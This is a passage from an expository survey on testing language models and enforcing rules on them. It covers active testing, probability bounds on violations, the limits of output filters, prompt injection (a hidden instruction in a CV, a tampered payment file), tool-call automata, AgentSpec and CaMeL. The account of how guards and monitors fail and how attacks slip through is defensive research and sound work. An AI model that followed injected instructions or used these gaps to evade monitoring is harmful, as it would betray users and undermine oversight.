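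If the company picks 100 requests at random, allowing repeats, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. It could instead draw half of its sample from the 100 difficult requests. The raw error rate would then be about 15.5%, which is far too high. To correct this, the company multiplies each result by the request's chance of selection under random sampling divided by its actual chance, which is 0.2 for difficult requests and 1.8 for the others. The estimate is then correct on average, and its standard error falls to 1.4 points.

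If the surrogate is useless, and the model makes mistakes equally often in both groups, the standard error rises to 2.5 points. A bad surrogate therefore makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as every request has some chance of selection.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used this approach, called active testing, on Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models. Most of the tasks were to classify short texts, for example as positive or negative. The surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. Their program preferred inputs on which the surrogate and the tested model disagreed most. It never picked the same input twice, which requires a slightly different weight. For the m-th of M tests from a pool of N inputs, the weight is

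1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the program chose that input. If it chooses at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

Active testing typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random selection, with a median of 32%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 32% reduction means that active testing can reach the same error with about a third fewer labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times its size. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the idea to tasks where the model writes free text and to models available only through an API. Its method needed 22.9% fewer expert labels on average for the same precision.

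Berrada and colleagues also tried using the surrogate's predicted labels directly in the estimate. This did well on one dataset but much worse than reweighting on the others. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) explains that the surrogate's errors then become part of the estimate. A fidelity score alone doesn't justify replacing the model with its abstraction in this way.

Reweighting can't correct wrong labels. In one case, active testing did poorly because the surrogate kept selecting mislabelled inputs. Of the 45 inputs with the highest losses, 75% had the wrong label. After Berrada and colleagues removed inputs with high losses, the problem disappeared.

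The same kind of correction helps estimate how often rare outputs occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled from an altered model that produces these outputs more often, then reweighted the results to match the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original.

### Searching a model with a regular expression

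Testers can also avoid the problem of an unfaithful abstraction by testing the model itself and using an automaton only for the specification. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) presents a system that does this. The user writes a regular expression, a compact notation for a regular language, such as the phrase "My phone number is" followed by groups of three, three and four digits. ReLM turns the expression into an automaton over characters, translates that into an automaton over tokens, and explores it while querying the model for probabilities.

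There are 10 billion such phone numbers, too many to test one by one. But once top-k excludes a sequence, ReLM can discard every number that begins with it. ReLM can sample matching strings at random or, as *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) describes, use Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the most probable ones first. If a complete search finds no match, the model can't generate any matching string from that prompt at those settings.

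In one test, Kuchnik and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL for George Washington's date of birth and allowed any date as an answer. The model's top answer was July 4, 1732. The correct answer, February 22, 1732, was among its top ten. A multiple-choice test could have missed this error, because its result depends on which dates the tester offers.

ReLM also searched for web addresses that the model might have memorised. It found working addresses 15 times faster than the best random-sampling setup, largely because it never tried the same one twice. In a search for insults, it succeeded on 2.5 times as many prompts when it allowed unusual tokenizations and one-character changes to the text. Part of that gain comes from the looser specification, and some of the changed words were no longer insults.

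The choice of specification can reverse a conclusion. When the query used standard tokenization, GPT-2 XL associated medicine and art more with women, and engineering and computer science more with men. When Kuchnik and colleagues also allowed one-character changes, the bias for art and business reversed direction. Both queries measured the real model, so these differences come from the queries and not from a poor abstraction. All of ReLM's experiments used GPT-2 models.

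### Bounding the probability of a violation

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt obeys a rule. The rule can be a DFA or any other program that always gives the same verdict on the same response.

BEAVER explores a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens, always extending the most probable sequence it hasn't yet resolved. When it reaches a complete response, it adds the response's probability to the lower bound if the response obeys the rule, or subtracts it from the upper bound if not. Responses it hasn't explored could still obey or break the rule, so their probability counts towards the upper bound but not the lower one.

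In Wadhwa and colleagues' example, a toy model receives a request to list the files in a folder, and the rule forbids certain commands, including `rm`, which deletes files. The first token is `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15 and `rm` with 0.12, and the rest is spread over other options. After `ls`, the model stops with probability 0.3, so the complete response `ls` has probability 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18. The table shows the complete responses in the order BEAVER checks them:

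| Complete response | Probability | Obeys the rule? | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 | 1 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Yes | 0.48 | 1 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.58 | 1 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | No | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here because no unresolved sequence has a probability above 0.08, the tolerance chosen for this example. It has run the network eight times. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program exploring the tree one sequence at a time could reach this tolerance in fewer runs. The true probability is between 0.58 and 0.91.

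Some rules let BEAVER reject a whole branch at once. Here it can reject the `rm` branch, because nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the violation, along with another forbidden command of probability 0.05. This lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and avoids three runs. With a DFA, the same shortcut applies whenever the automaton enters a state from which it can't reach an accepting one.

The main experiments used five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts per task. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt "risky" if the upper bound was below 0.9, "safe" if the lower bound was at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke violations, so the results don't describe ordinary use.

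| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based program, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the network. On insecure code, it identified 1.2 times as many with 1.5 times fewer runs. But the sampling program only added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it sampled and did not use how often violations occurred, which makes it a weak baseline for anyone who accepts statistical evidence. If 14 of 20 sampled responses are toxic, for example, there is less than a one in a billion chance that a model that is toxic at most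 10% of the time would produce such a result. Twenty responses of up to 32 tokens take at most 640 runs, and BEAVER averaged 595 on Gemma-3-12B, so its advantage in such cases is certainty more than speed.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also explore part of the tree, but they compute only a lower bound on the probability of a violation. Searching in the wrong places makes the bound less useful but never false. It can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

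BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, which many vendors don't provide, and each of its bounds applies to one prompt at temperature 1. The bounds are also only as meaningful as the rule being checked, which for toxic text depended on the output of another neural network. The probabilities can vary slightly between runs on a server. Wadhwa and colleagues give this as one reason some counts changed by up to two prompts when they repeated an experiment.

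Response length is a bigger obstacle. Many prompts remained open even though the responses had at most 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126.

For two reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning and used BEAVER only on the answer that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER still found the answer risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the examples they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

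## What the limits mean for filters, monitors and security

Tests and probability bounds estimate how often a language model breaks a rule, but people who secure software usually want to make violations impossible. With conventional programs, they can often prevent violations by defining exactly which inputs are allowed. A booking form might accept only dates written as four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. A small DFA can check this before any other code runs, so the rest of the program receives only strings of that form, whatever an attacker types. Formats with nested brackets need a stack as well as states, but a program can still decide whether any given string fits the format.

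A program that mixes an outsider's text with commands is open to attack. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's name straight into the query, the visitor can enter a "name" with punctuation that ends the data and begins a new command, which the database then carries out. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

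### Why prompts have no safe input language

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) explains why nothing equivalent exists for language models. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one string of tokens, and it uses all of them in the same way to predict the next token. A formal input language doesn't help, because a CV can contain almost any text, so a DFA for valid CVs would have to accept almost everything.

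Developers can train a model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, mark the CV as data, or try to detect injected instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but the model itself doesn't enforce the distinction they add between instructions and data. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The article recommends designing systems as if an attacker may take control of the model, and using ordinary software to limit what the model can do.

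### When can a filter be perfect?

Many companies nevertheless rely on filters that inspect the model's output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when such a filter can be perfect. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden strings, and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass". A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

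Their main theorem assumes that the model can produce any finite string. Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine for every string whether the policy forbids it.

If the policy is decidable, a program that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a string w. They can run the model on each combination of prompt and random seed until it produces w, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every string. They then give the guard w and the prompt that led to it, and the guard's output shows whether the policy forbids w. The search and the guard together therefore decide the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard, even if the guard is itself a language model.

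For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list those outputs in a table and reverse the guard's decision on each, which would make the policy decidable. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

A policy against programs that would delete a file when run is undecidable. For any program, one can write a second that simulates the first without deleting anything, then deletes a file if the simulation finishes. A guard that always judged the second program correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But a policy against programs that delete a file within their first million steps is decidable, because the guard can simulate each program for that many steps.

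Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead the recipient to do something harmful. The proof assumes an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so it isn't a theorem about persuading people.

### What the theorem leaves open

Guards can still enforce many policies exactly. If the forbidden texts form a regular language, such as all texts containing a phrase from a fixed list, a DFA can detect every one of them in one pass, with no false alarms. But it permits the same content in other words, so an exact guard can be useless if the policy doesn't cover what it was meant to prevent.

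An exact guard also exists whenever outputs have a maximum length, as they do in every real system, because a finite table could list all the forbidden outputs. Like the lookup table for a whole model, this table may be far too large to build. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce a correct guard for every length limit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect filter for any particular deployed model, but it doesn't show how to build one.

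The theorem also gives no lower bound on the average error. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks at most one output in a thousand, even if it makes mistakes on infinitely many strings.

A guard with a low average error can still allow large losses if attackers choose the inputs. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, and each such output causes a loss of at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $50 per use, however well the guard does on ordinary requests. Amer and colleagues therefore suggest that rules about meaning or effects specify a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and a given attacker. Testers can check such a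 rule, and it seems more honest than promising that the system will never produce harmful text.

### Filters that exist but take too long

Even where an exact guard exists, it may be too slow to be practical. Under cryptographic assumptions, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which no efficient filter can identify harmful outputs, even if it can run for longer than the model.

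Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That goes further than their proofs, which show that some models, constructed for the purpose, defeat all efficient filters. They acknowledge that such models may behave in contrived ways. The result rules out an efficient filter that works for every model without looking inside it. How well a particular filter works with a particular model has to be tested.

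### Monitors can wait for the action

A monitor checks each of a program's actions just before the program takes it and can stop the program. This is easier than a guard's task because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do. A policy for monitors is a set of forbidden action sequences, and a forbidden sequence stays forbidden whatever follows it. Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists if and only if this set is decidable.

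No guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but a monitor can let the program run and stop it before it deletes one. The monitor only has to compare each action with a list before it happens, but it must be able to observe and stop every action. If the harm lies in the content of a message rather than in the act of sending it, the monitor has to judge the text before delivery and faces the same limit as a guard.

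Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise a result by Fred Schneider that monitors that work by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a program breaks at a definite moment, such as "never pay without approval". Such a monitor can't enforce "pay every invoice eventually", because an unpaid invoice might still be paid later, so there is no moment when the monitor should step in.

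### A two-state automaton around the tools

These results favour putting the automaton around the model instead of trying to extract one from it. Suppose a company's assistant can read files and send messages, and must never send an external message after reading a private file. The following automaton enforces this rule:

| State | Read public file | Read private file | Send internal message | Send external message |
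|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Restricted | Open | Open |
| Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Block |

The assistant starts in the Open state. If it reads a private file, reads a public one and then tries to send an external message, the software refuses the third call. Two states are enough because the software only has to track whether the assistant has read a private file. In the temporal logic used earlier for transformers, a violation is a position where "send external and P(read private)" is true.

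This automaton limits what the agent can do, unlike the learned agent state machines described earlier, which record what an agent has done. It doesn't need to predict the model. Ordinary software stores the automaton's state, so no text that the model reads can change it. As with the enforced number formats, a proof about the automaton therefore holds for what the system does through these tools, whichever model the company uses.

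The automaton also blocks harmless messages. If the assistant has read a salary file and the user then asks it to email a customer about opening hours, the automaton blocks the email. A four-state version could also record whether the assistant has read text from outsiders, and block external messages only if the assistant has read both outside text and a private file. This would block fewer messages while still addressing prompt injection, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending private data by mistake.

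The guarantee also depends on the software recognising every relevant action. If the assistant can run code, a single call might both read a private file and contact an outside server, and the automaton would record only "run code". If the assistant copies a private file into a public folder, a new session that starts in the Open state can read the copy and send it. The company would have to label the private files correctly and either restrict these tools or include them in the automaton.

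### Rules for individual actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger might be a bank transfer, the condition that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, take a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

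An agent controlling a simulated robot arm carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result doesn't show how the rules would handle hazards that nobody had foreseen.

A coding agent was also given 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, the agent hadn't written the faulty code it was asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the programs outside those categories. In a human review, 58 of the flagged programs were judged harmless and allowed to run, so about one alarm in six was false.

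Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs took 10 to 25 seconds. Writing good rules is harder than checking them. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for the robot arm, they caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant, while another allowed a kettle full of wine to be put on the stove.

### Following the data

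Rules about actions can be more precise if the software tracks where the data in each action came from. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does this. One language model reads the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools, but never receives untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data and can only return values, such as an account number from an invoice. An instruction injected into the invoice therefore can't add a tool call to the program.

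It could still change the account number, so CaMeL labels every value with its origin and checks the labels before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email can't prevent an agent from emailing sensitive data, whereas CaMeL can refuse a particular email because of where its contents came from. In the salary file example, such a system could allow the message about opening hours.

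In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. This part combines each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks, giving 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain, so separating the two models is usually enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs are the main test of the label checks.

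With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%) with each of the two models tested. With the checks off, only 3 of 141 runs on the harder pairs let an attack through for one of the models. On this benchmark, the checks therefore prevented few additional attacks while cutting the number of completed ordinary runs by about half. The attacks were fixed in advance, though, and attackers who adapted to the system might succeed more often without the checks.

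Garby and colleagues built an agent that can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't solve this problem because they record that the payment details came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine. Preventing the agent from marking such data as trusted would block the attack, but it would also block every legitimate request of this kind.

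Information can also escape through parts of the system that the labels don't cover. CaMeL's interpreter tracks data inside the program, but an ordinary loop outside the interpreter restarts failed runs. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so repeated failures can gradually reveal that secret. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their system tracks information correctly if developers label the sources correctly and place checks at every sensitive tool. The proof doesn't cover anything a program marks as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and notes that guarantees about information flow depend on suitably confining the agents.

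### When the facts need interpretation

Monitoring software can read the name of a tool directly, but some rules depend on facts that it can't read this way, such as whether an assistant greeted a customer warmly before discussing the account. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to read each step and report which facts are true. A conventional program then checks the order of events against a formula in temporal logic.

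After each step, the program rewrites the formula to cover what must hold from then on. For the company's assistant, the formula starts as "after any reading of a private file, never send an external message". Once the assistant has read a private file, the formula becomes "never send an external message", and sending one makes it false. The rewritten formula does the same job as the automaton's state, and the program can also add it to the model's prompt as a reminder.

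Alamdari and colleagues tested this on records of agents planning deliveries, cooking in a text game and doing simulated science experiments. Small models that only labelled the facts for the program detected violations more accurately than the largest models that judged the whole record themselves. Giving those judges the correct facts for every step didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was following the order of events.

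A separate test with invented events supports this. Models had to say whether one event occurred at some point after another. The smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer distances. The strongest models handled this simple rule well even at long distances, but got worse with distance on a more complicated rule. Newer models may do better, but there seems to be little reason to use a language model for a check that a short program does without error.

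The method is sound only if every label is correct. Small error rates add up over a long record, as they do for next-token agreement. Not every error changes the verdict, but failing to label a single read of a private file could hide a violation. It therefore makes sense to take the facts from the software where a rule can refer to tool names, and to use a model only for the rest.

Alamdari and colleagues also used the method to prevent violations. Their program sampled what the agent might do over the next three steps. If a violation looked likely, it chose the best of five alternative outputs, added a reminder to the prompt, or switched to a version of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. Unlike blocking a tool call, these interventions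 don't guarantee that the agent will obey the rule.
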